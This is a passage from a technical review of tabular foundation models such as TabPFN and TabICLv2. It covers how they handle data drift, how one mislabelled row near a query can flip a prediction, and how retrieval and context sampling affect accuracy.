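| Artificial loan applications | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Artificial data with recurring rules | 76.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 73.7% |

The damage ranged from one percentage point for rain to almost 20 for households, so old rows probably start to harm the model's predictions sooner when the data change faster.

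A longer context can lower accuracy when the labelling rule changes, because outdated rows stay in it for longer. In the loan data, the rule changed suddenly three times in 30,000 applications, while the applicants themselves stayed much the same. When the context holds the 1,000 most recent applications, half of its rows follow the new rule only after 500 new applications. A 100-row context reaches that point after 50, but it gives the model less to learn from the rest of the time. TabICLv2's accuracy was 92.1% with 100 rows, 93.8% with 500 and 93.5% with 1,000. On the rain data, which had no such sudden changes built in, accuracy rose steadily from 78.8% with 100 rows to 81.8% with 1,000.

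Verma and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways to choose which rows to keep. On these two tasks, neither beat keeping the most recent rows by more than 0.2 points. One did help with the household data when the true labels arrived late, because the newest labelled rows were then already old.

Helli and colleagues instead changed the pretraining of TabPFN. To train Drift-Resilient TabPFN, they generated tables in which some causal links changed over time. A second random network took time as its input and set the strength of those links in each period. The model received the period of every row and was trained to predict labels in later periods, so it could learn to follow a trend beyond the last context row. Most of the improvement came from these tables, and the special encoding of time added little.

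They tested the model on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets, using earlier periods as context and later ones as queries. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds:

| Model and context | Artificial data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, all periods without dates | 0.467 | 0.668 |
| TabPFN, all periods with dates | 0.567 | 0.661 |
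| TabPFN, latest period only | 0.574 | 0.637 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN, all periods with dates | 0.697 | 0.682 |

Dropping the old rows helped ordinary TabPFN on the artificial data, where the changes were stronger on average. It lowered the score on the real data, presumably because many old rows were still useful. Adding the dates as a column helped almost as much on the artificial data and kept all the rows.

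Drift-Resilient TabPFN was clearly better on the artificial data but only modestly better on the real data. There, compared with the strongest competing method on each measure, it raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.6% and AUC only from 0.820 to 0.822. Its probabilities were more reliable, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.083 to 0.062. When the query rows came from the same periods as the context, so nothing had changed between them, it was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN (81.4% against 82.2%).

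Verma and colleagues later compared Drift-Resilient TabPFN with newer models on nine tasks, giving each model the most recent rows. It averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the original TabPFN, which has the same size and architecture. TabICLv2 averaged 86.0% without special pretraining for change, but Drift-Resilient TabPFN came first on the loan applications, narrowly ahead of TabFM, a Google model with more than 60 times as many parameters.

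## Measurements inside tabular models of how one row moves a prediction

Two studies from 2026 examined the influence of individual rows inside tabular models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* worked out how different models turn their internal vectors into a label, and Alparslan traced the effect of a mislabelled copy of the query row inside a model.

### Two ways of reaching a label

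The first study examined three models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, on 49 classification datasets. All three are about 85% or 86% accurate, but they compute their predictions differently.

TabPFNv2 acts like a weighted vote. In the tenth of its 12 layers, the query row's attention suddenly concentrates on a handful of context rows. Added up for each label, as in the lender's example, these attention weights had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's final probabilities. The correlation was higher with two classes (0.93) than with ten (0.80). Forcing this one layer to weight all context rows equally reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

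The weights reflect a similarity the model has learned, which differs from distance in the table. Distance between the original feature values explained only 22% of the variation in the weights on average, while distance between the model's vectors one layer earlier explained 48%. A bad row that looks far from the query row in the table may therefore be close to it inside the model.

TabICLv2 has no layer with such sharp attention. Its final vectors cluster by class, and a simple rule reproduces most of its predictions. The rule averages the vectors of the context rows with each label, then chooses the label whose average is nearest to the query row's vector. It was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the full model. No single layer is essential, but using equal attention weights in all 12 layers at once lowered accuracy from 86% to 57%.

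To check that the two models really differ, the researchers applied each rule to the internal vectors or attention weights of every model:

| Model | Its own output | Attention vote | Five nearest rows | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 76.9% |

The class-average rule does not describe TabPFNv2, and the attention vote does not describe TabICLv2. Mitra is closer to TabPFNv2. For TabICLv2, a majority vote among the five nearest rows did as well as the class averages, so the comparison rules out an attention vote but doesn't show which of the other two rules describes the model better. The class-average rule predicts labels better than probabilities. In two earlier versions of TabICL, the rule's log loss was about three times the model's.

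For TabPFNv2, the vote is a description that researchers fitted from outside. Prior Labs built the weighted vote described at the start into TabPFN-3 as its final step, replacing the earlier output network. TabPFN-3.5 has the same final step, so Alparslan could read the vote's weights directly.

### Wrong labels on the most central rows

If predictions depend on rows that the model finds similar to the query row, wrong labels should do the most harm on rows that are similar to many others. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* tested this on 24 of the datasets by flipping the labels of the most central 15% of context rows. It also trained XGBoost and a small conventional neural network on the same altered rows for comparison.

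| Model | Accuracy with original labels | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | −3.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | −3.3 |
| Mitra | 88.1% | −2.8 |
| Conventional neural network | 85.0% | −2.8 |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | −4.8 |

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost more than the conventional network, which the study takes as a sign that their similarity-based rules make them vulnerable. The evidence for this is thin because the difference is less than one point, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and XGBoost lost more than any of them without using either rule. The study also has no matched random control to show that central rows matter more than others, since none of its eight manipulations flipped the same number of labels at random.

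In another test, the researchers added a few mislabelled rows at the exact centre of each class, at least three per class. The three tabular foundation models lost only 0.2 or 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The centre of a class is an average, and few real query rows are likely to lie close enough to it for the mislabelled rows to affect their predictions.

### A wrong label on a copy of the query row

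In the copying experiment mentioned earlier, Alparslan instead gave the bad row exactly the same features as the query row. The 30 datasets had two classes and only numerical features, and the contexts held between 432 and 2,400 rows. For about 1,300 query rows that each model had predicted correctly, the study replaced one to five random context rows with mislabelled copies of the query row. It also trained three conventional models on the same altered contexts. The table gives the share of previously correct predictions that became wrong, averaged over the datasets.

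| Mislabelled copies | TabICLv2 | TabPFN-3.5 | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 98.7% | 52% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

When the copies had true labels, only one prediction flipped across all datasets, models and numbers of copies. A single correctly labelled copy corrected 79% of the initially wrong predictions in TabICLv2 and 84% in TabPFN-3.5.

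The damage hardly spread to the other test rows. Their average AUC changed by at most 0.001, and AUC changed by no more than about 0.010 on any dataset, so someone monitoring the model's overall performance would not have noticed the damage. AUC measures only the ranking of rows, however, so a few close neighbours of the query row could still have received a different label.

One row in a context of 2,400 is about 0.04% of the labels. In the earlier test, flipping 15% of the labels, which would be 360 rows in a context of this size, lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 by less than four points. That result is an average over all query rows, while the single-row result concerns a query row chosen in advance. Together they show that how close a mislabeled row is to the query row can matter more than how many rows are mislabeled. A lender whose table is 99.9% correct can still get a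 wrong prediction for an applicant if a nearly identical applicant in the table is mislabeled.

Individual datasets also differed widely from the average. In TabICLv2, one mislabelled copy flipped every prediction on two datasets and none on three others. On one of those three, two copies flipped 2% of the predictions and five flipped 98%. With TabPFN-3.5, two copies flipped every prediction on that same dataset.

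A correctly labelled duplicate of the query row strongly protected its prediction against mislabelled copies. By chance, 17 query rows from four datasets had at least one exact duplicate with the true label in the context. None of their predictions flipped after one mislabelled copy was added. After five copies, 14 predictions among all query rows still held in TabICLv2 and 12 in TabPFN-3.5, and most of these rows had such a duplicate. The rows with duplicates whose predictions did flip had at most three each. Two rows with identical features and opposite labels presumably almost cancel out, so the prediction depends on the other rows. Seventeen cases are too few to show how many duplicates are enough.

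A mislabelled exact copy of the query row is the worst case for a label error, because no other row can have closer features. On average, only about 2% of test rows had an exact duplicate in the original context. An ordinary mislabelled row will usually be less similar to the query row, and Alparslan didn't test near copies, so the figures of 53% and 65% are not estimates of the harm from a typical labelling mistake.

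### How one label changes the weight of others

The next table splits TabPFN-3.5's final vote after one mislabelled copy into three parts to show where the change comes from. Predictions that flipped are shown separately from those that did not.

| Predictions | Rows with the true label | Genuine rows with the wrong label | The copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, before the copy | 89.0% | 11.0% | – |
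| Flipped, with the copy | 23.5% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| Held, before the copy | 97.4% | 2.6% | – |
| Held, with the copy | 69.1% | 14.7% | 16.2% |

Here the "genuine rows with the wrong label" are correct records of other cases, but their label is wrong for this query row. In the lender's example, they would be customers who repaid, while the applicant is going to default.

The copy usually has the largest weight of any single row, but its 31% isn't enough to change the prediction by itself. If it had taken that share and left the other rows in their old proportions, as in the lender's example, the genuine rows with the wrong label would have had 0.69 × 11%, or 7.6%, of the weight. The wrong label would then have had 38.6% in total, and the prediction would not have changed. Instead, the weight on those genuine rows rose to 45.5%, which brought the wrong label's total to 76.5%.

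If each row's attention score were fixed, adding the copy would reduce the weight of every other row, and no group of them could quadruple its share. The copy must therefore have changed the scores. It can do this because the final vote comes after 24 layers in which the query row and the context rows all attend to the context. Each context row's vector includes its label, so the copy's label can alter the vectors of the query row or other context rows before the vote. Alparslan couldn't tell which of these vectors changed, because the study only recorded the weights and did not intervene in the earlier layers.

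The balance between the two effects depends on the dataset and the number of copies. In the flipped predictions on a dataset of banknotes, the copy held 64% of the vote, enough to flip them on its own. On a dataset of wines, it held 21%, while genuine rows with the wrong label held 77%. In predictions that flipped after three copies, the copies held 72% of the vote, genuine rows with the wrong label 24%, and rows with the true label 4%. The model is then very confident in the wrong label, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would not catch the error.

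Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, found the same kind of interaction when models predict numbers. They call it joint processing and explain it with house prices. In a model with fixed weights, the predicted price is

ŷ = b + Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is the price of a nearby house that has been sold and its weight aᵢ depends only on features such as size and location. The one-layer model that Collins and colleagues analysed is of this type. Another model might give little weight to an unusually high price if it is the only one, but more weight if several neighbouring houses also sold for a lot. Changing one price would then change the weight of another. To test for this, one can measure how strongly label i affects the prediction and see whether that effect changes when label j changes.

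There is a complication, which gives the paper its title. Before the network sees the labels, the software rescales them to a fixed mean and spread. Ordinary derivatives also take in how the network would respond to labels that break this rule, which it never receives. For example, a fixed-weight model could contain the extra term

q(Σᵢ yᵢ² − r²)

where the yᵢ are now the rescaled labels and r² is the value that rescaling always gives to the sum of their squares. The term is zero for every input the network can get, so it never affects a prediction. But its second derivative with respect to each label is 2q, and a naive test would report that the weights change.

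Nguyen and colleagues removed this artefact, along with effects in which a label changes only its own influence, for instance when a model damps extreme values. Some interaction between labels remained in all five public tabular models they tested. Untrained copies of the same networks, with random weights, had far less of it, so it seems to come mostly from training. Most of the interaction disappeared when the researchers treated the attention scores as constants in the calculation.

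This agrees with the shift in TabPFN-3.5's vote, which also involves attention weights. The support is indirect because the tests made very small changes to numerical labels, whereas a mislabelled copy has an entirely different class. Still, both results are evidence against explaining these models with a formula in which the weights depend only on the features. Joint processing can also either reduce or increase the harm from a wrong label. Giving less weight to an isolated high price protects the prediction against an error, but in the vote above, one false label made true but misleading rows count for more.

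### The query row's vector in TabICL

TabICLv2 computes its probabilities from the query row's last vector with a small network rather than a final vote. If the model assigns that vector to the nearest class average, one mislabelled row should be nearly harmless, since it is one of perhaps a thousand rows in the average for its class.

Alparslan compared the directions of the class averages with and without the mislabelled copy and found that they barely changed, with an average cosine of at least 0.998, where 1 means no change. The query row's vector moved much more. In predictions that flipped after one copy, its average cosine with the original vector was 0.78, equivalent to a turn of about 39 degrees. After five copies, it was 0.51, or about 59 degrees.

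The study divided the vector's similarity to the wrong class's average by its similarity to the right class's average, so a ratio above 1 means that the query row is closer to the wrong class. After one copy, the ratio rose from 0.82 to 1.05 in predictions that flipped and from 0.75 to 0.90 in those that held. The vectors in the predictions that held started further from the wrong class and moved less towards it. A correctly labelled copy moved the vector slightly towards the right class.

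The vector's nearest neighbors also changed. Before the copy, about one of the 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. Afterwards, an average of 20.7 had the wrong label when the prediction flipped, and 6.6 when it did not.

The class-average rule doesn't fit every case, since after one copy about a quarter of the flipped query rows were still closer to the average of the right class. A majority among the 25 nearest rows fits a little better, as 643 of the 690 flipped query rows had mostly wrong labels around them. This agrees with the comparison of rules, where near neighbours worked as well as class averages. But the final network's only input is the query row's vector, so Alparslan treats the new neighbourhood as a result of the movement and not as the reason for the flip.

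One copy flips about 12 percentage points fewer predictions in TabICLv2 than in TabPFN-3.5. This may be because the copy can change a TabICLv2 prediction only by turning the query row's vector, while in TabPFN-3.5 its label also counts directly in the vote. The difference gives little protection in practice, since it shrank to about three points by the third copy.

### The same error in trained models

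Conventional models trained on the altered rows also have this weakness, so it isn't specific to in-context learning. They help explain it too, because they work in simpler ways.

The random forest was the most vulnerable because of its default settings. It consists of 100 trees, each trained on rows drawn at random with replacement, so any given row ends up in about 63 of them. The trees keep splitting the data until every final group contains only one label. In each tree that includes the mislabelled copy, the query row therefore lands in the copy's group and gets the wrong label. These trees are a majority, so they decide the prediction. A true duplicate of the query row prevents this, because no split can separate two rows with identical features. All 16 of the forest's predictions that held after one copy had such a duplicate.

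Logistic regression, at the other extreme, fits one weight per feature to the entire table, so a single row has almost no influence anywhere, including at its own position. One copy changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.003. But the model can't follow local patterns either, and its average AUC on the original data was 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICLv2 and 0.962 for TabPFN-3.5. Sensitivity to nearby rows probably accounts for much of the tabular foundation models' accuracy on these tables, and it also makes them follow a false row.

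CatBoost's 52% is close to TabICLv2's 53%, but the two models are vulnerable on different datasets. On a set of pulsar measurements, one copy flipped 59% of CatBoost's predictions and none of either tabular foundation model's. On electricity prices, one copy flipped 10% of CatBoost's predictions, 50% of TabICLv2's and 87% of TabPFN-3.5's. Across all 30 datasets, the rank correlation was 0.80 between the two tabular foundation models, but only 0.10 and 0.21 between CatBoost and each of them. A table that is safe with one type of model may therefore not be safe with another. The percentages give only a rough comparison of the types, because the study chose datasets on which the tabular foundation models did well and ran every model at its default settings.

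### Whether following the false row is a mistake

Alparslan argues that the models infer soundly from false evidence, because they can't check whether a label is true and an exact copy of the query row is the most relevant observation that one row can provide. Alparslan cites three signs of sound inference: the prediction follows whichever label the copy has, more copies have a stronger effect, and correctly labeled copies counteract falsely labeled ones.

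These signs are compatible with sound inference but don't establish it. The random forest shows all three, though it only gives each query row the label of the rows in its final group. A stricter test is whether the prediction changes by the right amount, which depends on how common label errors are.

Suppose that rows with identical features always have the same true label. Let p be the probability, before the copy appears, that the query row's true label is the one the copy will carry, and let ε be the share of labels that are wrong. After the copy, the odds in favour of its label should be

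p/(1 − p) × (1 − ε)/ε

Suppose a model gives a label probability p, and a copy of the query row with that label is then added to the context. This one copy should flip the prediction to that label only if p is greater than ε, the share of labels that are wrong. If p is 11% and 5% of labels are wrong, the probability should rise to 70% and the prediction should flip. If 20% of labels are wrong, the probability should rise only to 33% and the prediction should hold. If the outcome depends partly on luck, as with loan repayment, a single copy is weaker evidence and should move the prediction less.

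TabPFN-3.5's average votes are roughly what this formula gives for a plausible error rate. The average vote rose from 11% to 76.5% in the predictions that flipped, which corresponds to an ε of about 4%, and from 2.6% to 30.9% in those that held, which corresponds to about 6%. But the averages combine very different datasets, and some don't fit the formula at a plausible error rate. On the banknotes, one copy flipped 68% of the predictions, even though the wrong label had less than 0.05% of the vote beforehand. Flipping on that evidence would be sound only if fewer than one label in 2,000 were wrong.

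The models may rely so heavily on a single label because of their pretraining, since the published descriptions of their artificial tables don't mention randomly flipped labels. This reliance could also be a reasonable response to a very clean table, where similar rows rarely have different labels. If the second explanation is right, a mislabelled copy should flip fewer predictions when the context visibly contains many other label errors. Alparslan used only contexts with their original labels, so this is still untested.

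## Trials of retrieval and sampling

A mislabelled copy of the query row does so much damage because tabular models rely heavily on the rows most similar to the query. Retrieval also relies on similarity, keeping only the labelled rows most like the query before the model reads the context. This removes distractor rows but keeps a mislabelled row that resembles the query.

### Nearest-neighbour retrieval

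The simplest version has four steps:

1. Turn every row into a list of numbers on comparable scales, usually by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each category gets its own column of zeros and ones.
2. Measure the distance from the query row to every labelled row.
3. Keep the k nearest rows.
4. Give the model those k rows as its context and read off the prediction.

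This example uses the lender's four customers, plus the distractor row and the mislabelled row from the first section. Both columns are in thousands of dollars, so the distances need no rescaling. The weights are the same invented ones as before.

| Row | Distance from the applicant | Repaid | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled row | 1.4 | yes (wrong) | 8 |
| Customer 1 | 2.8 | no | 8 |
| Customer 2 | 3.2 | no | 7 |
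| Customer 3 | 23.1 | yes | 3 |
| Customer 4 | 24.3 | yes | 2 |
| Distractor row | 269.6 | yes | 1 |

With all six rows, the probability of "yes" is 14/29, or 0.48. With k = 3, retrieval drops the distractor row and the two customers with little debt, and the probability falls to 8/23, or 0.35, which makes the correct prediction, "no", clearer. But with k = 1, only the mislabelled row remains, and the model predicts "yes" with certainty.

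Researchers had already used retrieval to choose demonstrations for language models, some by comparing text embeddings and others by training a separate retriever. *LoGIC* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work found substantial differences in accuracy from the choice of demonstrations alone. But similar demonstrations aren't always better. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, three long retrieved solutions did far worse than three random ones.

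### Retrieval and fine-tuning in LoCalPFN

Thomas, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied retrieval to tabular foundation models in *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models*. The original TabPFN was trained on contexts of at most 1,024 rows, and its memory use grew with the square of the number of rows, so users with larger tables often gave it a random sample. A random sample of fixed size doesn't improve as the table grows, but retrieval searches the whole table and can find closer neighbours in a larger one.

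Retrieval also helped when the whole table fitted into the context. Thomas and colleagues generated tables of 1,000 points arranged in concentric circles of two classes. TabPFN couldn't separate three pairs of circles with all 1,000 points as context, but it could with only the 100 points nearest to each query.

They then combined retrieval with fine-tuning in a method they called LoCalPFN. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights on the new dataset, so it goes beyond in-context learning. The model was trained on groups of neighbouring rows to predict some rows in each group from the others. The table gives the AUC on 95 real datasets, averaged over the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of extreme results.

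| Method | All datasets | Under 2,000 rows | 2,000 rows or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, random context | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.927 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| Retrieval only | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.955 |
| Fine-tuning on random contexts, then retrieval | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.946 |
| LoCalPFN | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.968 |

Retrieval alone raised the AUC by 0.026 and fine-tuning alone by 0.017, while LoCalPFN, which combines them, raised it by 0.041. This is nearly the sum of the two gains, but only because the fine-tuning used neighbouring rows. When the model was fine-tuned on random contexts instead, adding retrieval raised the overall AUC by only 0.004 and lowered it on the larger datasets. A model tuned to one kind of context may do worse with another.

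On tables of 10,000 rows or more, the comparison between the first and third lines includes a matched random control. Both contexts held 1,000 rows, so the gain must come from which rows the model received. TabPFN also reached 0.943 overall without retrieval, using up to 3,000 random rows, when Thomas and colleagues averaged 32 predictions made with the columns and classes in different orders. They didn't combine this averaging with retrieval, so the two might have worked better together.

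Without fine-tuning, retrieving more neighbours helped only up to about 100. The AUC was 0.923 with at most 20 neighbours, 0.935 with 50 and 0.943 with 100, with no further gain up to 500. Contexts with few neighbours also led to more overfitting, meaning a higher loss on new rows than on training rows, as one would expect if a few unrepresentative rows, mislabelled or not, have too much influence.

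### Retrieval guided by the model's attention

Distance treats every column alike, although some columns may have nothing to do with the label. Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, instead used the attention of TabPFN-3 to choose rows, adapting a method from another tabular model, LimiX. The procedure runs the model twice:

1. Run TabPFN-3 on the full set of labelled rows, called the pool, and record how much attention each query row gives to each labelled row in the last in-context layer.
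2. For each query, keep the 500 rows with the most attention.
3. Put queries with similar lists of rows into the same group.
4. Give each group a context with every row that any of its queries retrieved, and run the model again.

Grouping queries saves time because many of them share one context, but it also means a query's prediction can depend on which other queries arrive with it.

Retrieval had mixed results on 15 datasets from TabArena. It reduced the error by 5.4% on a sky survey and by 0.6% on diamond prices, but raised it by 8.9% on wine quality and by 4.3% on customer churn. On the other 11 datasets, the confidence intervals included zero. The five smallest of those weren't a real test of retrieval, because they had about 500 to 1,000 labelled rows and the typical group's context still contained at least 93% of them.

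Ning and colleagues then turned to five larger tables, where a context can contain far more distractor rows. They compared retrieval with the full context on all five and added a matched random control. The control kept the same query groups and the same number of rows per group, but drew the rows at random. These are the log losses on three of the tables:

| Table | Rows in the pool | All rows | Random rows | Retrieved rows |
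|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 500,000 | 0.0728 | 0.1613 | 0.0558 |
| Poker-Hand | 900,000 | 0.3928 | 0.5272 | 0.0469 |
| Higgs | 900,000 | 0.4885 | 0.5018 | 0.4859 |
| Higgs | 2,900,000 | 0.4759 | 0.4911 | 0.4717 |

Retrieved rows cut the log loss relative to random rows by 65% on Covertype, 91% on Poker-Hand, and 3% and 4% on Higgs. These figures measure how much the choice of rows matters when the context has to be small. If the full table fits in the context, the relevant figure is the gain over using all rows, which was about 23% on Covertype, 88% on Poker-Hand and less than 1% on Higgs. Random rows always did worse than the full context, so a smaller context did not help by itself.

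The measure of similarity also made a large difference. Ning and colleagues tried a second method that gave each group of queries the 100,000 rows nearest to the group's centre, using ordinary distance. It beat the full context only on Poker-Hand, by 12%, and raised the log loss on the other four tables, by 68% on Covertype. This may be partly because rows near the centre of a group are not necessarily near each query in it. But ordinary distance is also a poor guide to which rows are relevant to the model, as the measurements inside TabPFNv2 showed. In Poker-Hand, for instance, the label is the type of hand that five cards make, and two hands of the same type can contain completely different cards.

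### A failure on a table with a rare class

The fifth table, COMET_MC, has two classes, and the rarer one makes up only 1.7% of the rows. With a pool of 900,000 rows, attention-guided retrieval increased the log loss about fifteenfold:

| Context | Log loss | AUC | Share of the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.0151 | 0.998 | 1.7% |
| Retrieved rows | 0.2302 | 0.950 | 40.3% (median) |
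| Random rows, same number | 0.0158 | 0.998 | 1.7% |
| Retrieved rows, class shares restored | 0.1270 | 0.569 | 1.7% |

A model that ignored the features and gave every query a 1.7% chance of belonging to the rarer class would have a log loss of about 0.086, so retrieval did worse than using no features.

Random contexts of the same size as the retrieved ones did almost as well as the full table, so the small size of the retrieved contexts was not the cause. The typical group's context had only 977 rows, so this task is easy with ordinary rows. The retrieved contexts were small because retrieval picked the same rows repeatedly. A typical group contained 2,270 queries that each retrieved 500 rows, so its 977 distinct rows came from 1,135,000 selections. On the other tables in the random-control test, the typical group's context had between 41,000 and 154,000 distinct rows.

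The retrieved rows also gave a false picture of how common the two classes are. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on another tabular model, gives the formula for what happens when class shares change but the rows within each class stay typical of it:

p′(y | x) ∝ a(y) p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the original probability of label y, and a(y) is the factor by which label y has become more or less common. With two classes, the odds of the rarer class are multiplied by

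(0.403 / 0.597) / (0.017 / 0.983) ≈ 39

A query with a 1% chance of belonging to the rarer class would then get a predicted probability of 28%. If it belongs to the common class, its log loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.33. Class skew of this size could by itself produce a log loss like the one Ning and colleagues observed.

The formula explains only part of the failure. If every query's odds had risen by the same factor, the ranking of the queries would not have changed, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.998. But the skew differed between groups, which can change the ranking across groups and may explain some of the drop to 0.950.

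Restoring the class shares did not solve the problem either. Ning and colleagues replaced the over-represented class's least-attended rows with random rows of the other class until the shares matched the pool. The log loss fell only to 0.1270, and the AUC dropped to 0.569, little better than guessing. At a share of 1.7%, a context of 977 rows has about 17 rows of the rarer class. The random contexts had about as many and still reached an AUC of 0.998, so the problem must be which rows the repaired contexts contained. The repair kept the rows with the most attention, which may have been unusual for their class.

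Ning and colleagues also found that groups with more class skew had larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the groups with a larger share of the rarer class also tended to have fewer distinct rows, so the data can't separate the two causes. A user could check for both warning signs before knowing the queries' true labels, by counting the distinct rows and comparing the class shares with those of the pool, although the study didn't test this.

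Retrieval normally produces some class skew, which is often useful. If most of the customers similar to an applicant defaulted, the context should lean towards default. The skew becomes a problem when a class disappears. In Ning and colleagues' procedure, a class with no rows in the context gets a probability of zero. If the lender retrieves only customers who defaulted and the applicant then repays, the log loss is infinite unless the software sets a minimum probability. Keeping a few rows from every class would avoid this.

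### Which rows make a good small context

Retrieval builds a new context for each query or group of queries. A simpler option is to pick one small context and use it for every query. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (Abdullah, 2026) studies what such a context should contain, using TabPFN-3 on 15 datasets with 208 to 5,000 rows.

Abdullah first drew 20 random contexts of each size. Larger contexts gave better and more stable results on every dataset. On a diabetes dataset, the average AUC rose from 0.738 with 16 rows to 0.872 with 256. With 16 rows, individual draws ranged from 0.503, which is near chance, to 0.839. A matched random control with a small context therefore needs many draws.

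Next, Abdullah tested whether a context works better when it resembles the full table. One measure was the average difference between the column means of the context and those of the table. Contexts with a larger difference had a lower AUC on all 15 datasets, with an overall correlation of −0.55. But this correlation combined contexts of different sizes. A larger random sample has means closer to those of the table and also gives the model more to learn from, so size alone could produce a correlation like this.

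A controlled test removed that problem by fixing the size at 128 rows and keeping the class shares the same. One method added rows so as to keep the context's means as close as possible to the table's. Another chose the rows farthest from the centre of the data. If matching the means were what helps, the first method should have won. These are the AUCs on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Means matched | Random | Farthest from the centre |
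|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.488 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Blood donation | 0.389 | 0.694 | 0.732 |
| Spam | 0.677 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Credit | 0.601 | 0.765 | 0.708 |
| Software defects | 0.530 | 0.797 | 0.661 |
| Sonar | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.897 |

Choosing rows to match the means did worse than choosing distant rows on 9 of the 15 datasets, often by a wide margin. The matching method did worse because it picked rows that lie close together and left most of the feature space empty. A lender who represents all customers by a handful of average ones gets the averages right but learns nothing about customers with unusually high or low debt. Random contexts, however, had a higher AUC than distant rows on 11 datasets.

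Abdullah then built contexts in six ways to separate the effect of matching the means from that of covering the feature space. Greater coverage, measured by the average distance between context rows, predicted a higher AUC, while matching the means had essentially no effect after controlling for coverage. But the relationship with coverage was weak. The partial correlation was 0.22, so coverage explained about 5% of the remaining variation, and the correlation was negative on five datasets. The evidence from the controlled test that a narrow context does harm is more convincing than the evidence from the correlation that more coverage always helps.

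Methods designed to spread the rows out brought little benefit over random sampling. Abdullah compared random contexts of 128 rows with contexts chosen by two such methods. K-means divides the data into clusters and takes the row nearest each cluster's centre, while farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the row farthest from those already chosen. The mean AUC over the 15 datasets was 0.905 for random rows, 0.907 for k-means and 0.902 for farthest-point sampling. K-means took several hundred times as long as random sampling, but still only 0.22 seconds, so on tables this small its lack of a clear gain is a stronger argument against it than its running time.

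In two further tests, Abdullah started with 128 random rows and either duplicated or dropped some of them. Duplicating up to 70% of the rows changed the AUC by no more than about 1.5 points on 13 datasets, but lowered it from 0.686 to 0.583 on the blood donation data. The features in that dataset predict the label only weakly, so duplication probably gave extra weight to rows that happened to be misleading. Dropping half the rows lowered the AUC by less than one point on the easier datasets, but by 7.6 points on sonar and 7.1 on blood donation.

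These results are consistent with the large gains from retrieval, because a shared context has to serve every query and so needs rows from all parts of the table, while a retrieved context only needs to cover the area around its own queries. *CRUMB* (Heredge, Villani and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations. Its method groups similar queries and chooses rows for each group that match the distribution of its queries. This combination clearly helped, but choosing rows the same way for all queries at once was only marginally better than random sampling, and grouping the queries but giving each group random rows was no better.

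### The case for using every row

Choosing rows is unnecessary if the model can read the whole table and ignore irrelevant rows. The main obstacle has been memory. *Chunked TabPFN* (Sergazinov and Yin, 2025) partly removed this obstacle by computing attention in blocks. For each query, the method keeps a running total of the weights and another of the weighted values, then divides the second by the first at the end. The result matches ordinary attention, apart from rounding, but the model never has to store all the scores at once.

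One trial gave TabPFNv2 far more than the 10,000 rows it was designed for. On 15 large datasets, the average AUC rose steadily up to 100,000 rows, while errors on numerical targets stopped improving at about 20,000. About half of the datasets showed clear gains and the rest stayed flat, which suggests that the distractor rows in a large table often do little damage. However, the added rows were a random sample of the same table, so they also included more evidence rows. Adding only distractor rows could have given a different result.

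Direct comparisons also tend to favour the full context. Heredge and colleagues ranked five ways of building a context for TabICLv2 on all 51 TabArena datasets. One used the full context, and the other four were limited to 10% of the rows. The full context had the best average rank (2.20), followed by nearest-neighbour retrieval (2.78) and their own method (2.98), with random rows last (3.74). Retrieval recovered much, but not all, of what random sampling lost.

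Hosseinzadeh, Labach and colleagues (2026), in *TabDPT-Turbo*, went further and removed retrieval from TabDPT, which had depended on it. Three of them had also worked on LoCalPFN. The new version was trained on contexts of up to 32,000 rows and scales its attention with context length, which counters dilution. The full context beat retrieval at every number of neighbours except 8,192. With 8,192 neighbours, retrieval had a mean AUC of 0.917 and a mean R² of 0.83, against 0.915 and 0.80 for the full context, but took nearly 1,000 times as long.

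Retrieval may add little because the model already does it internally. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a good tabular model learns to find the relevant rows in its context and combine their labels. Models that were better at finding these rows also predicted better. If attention already gives distant rows almost no weight, removing them beforehand changes little. The original TabPFN was probably worse at finding relevant rows, which would explain why retrieval helped it on the concentric circles even when all the points fitted into the context.

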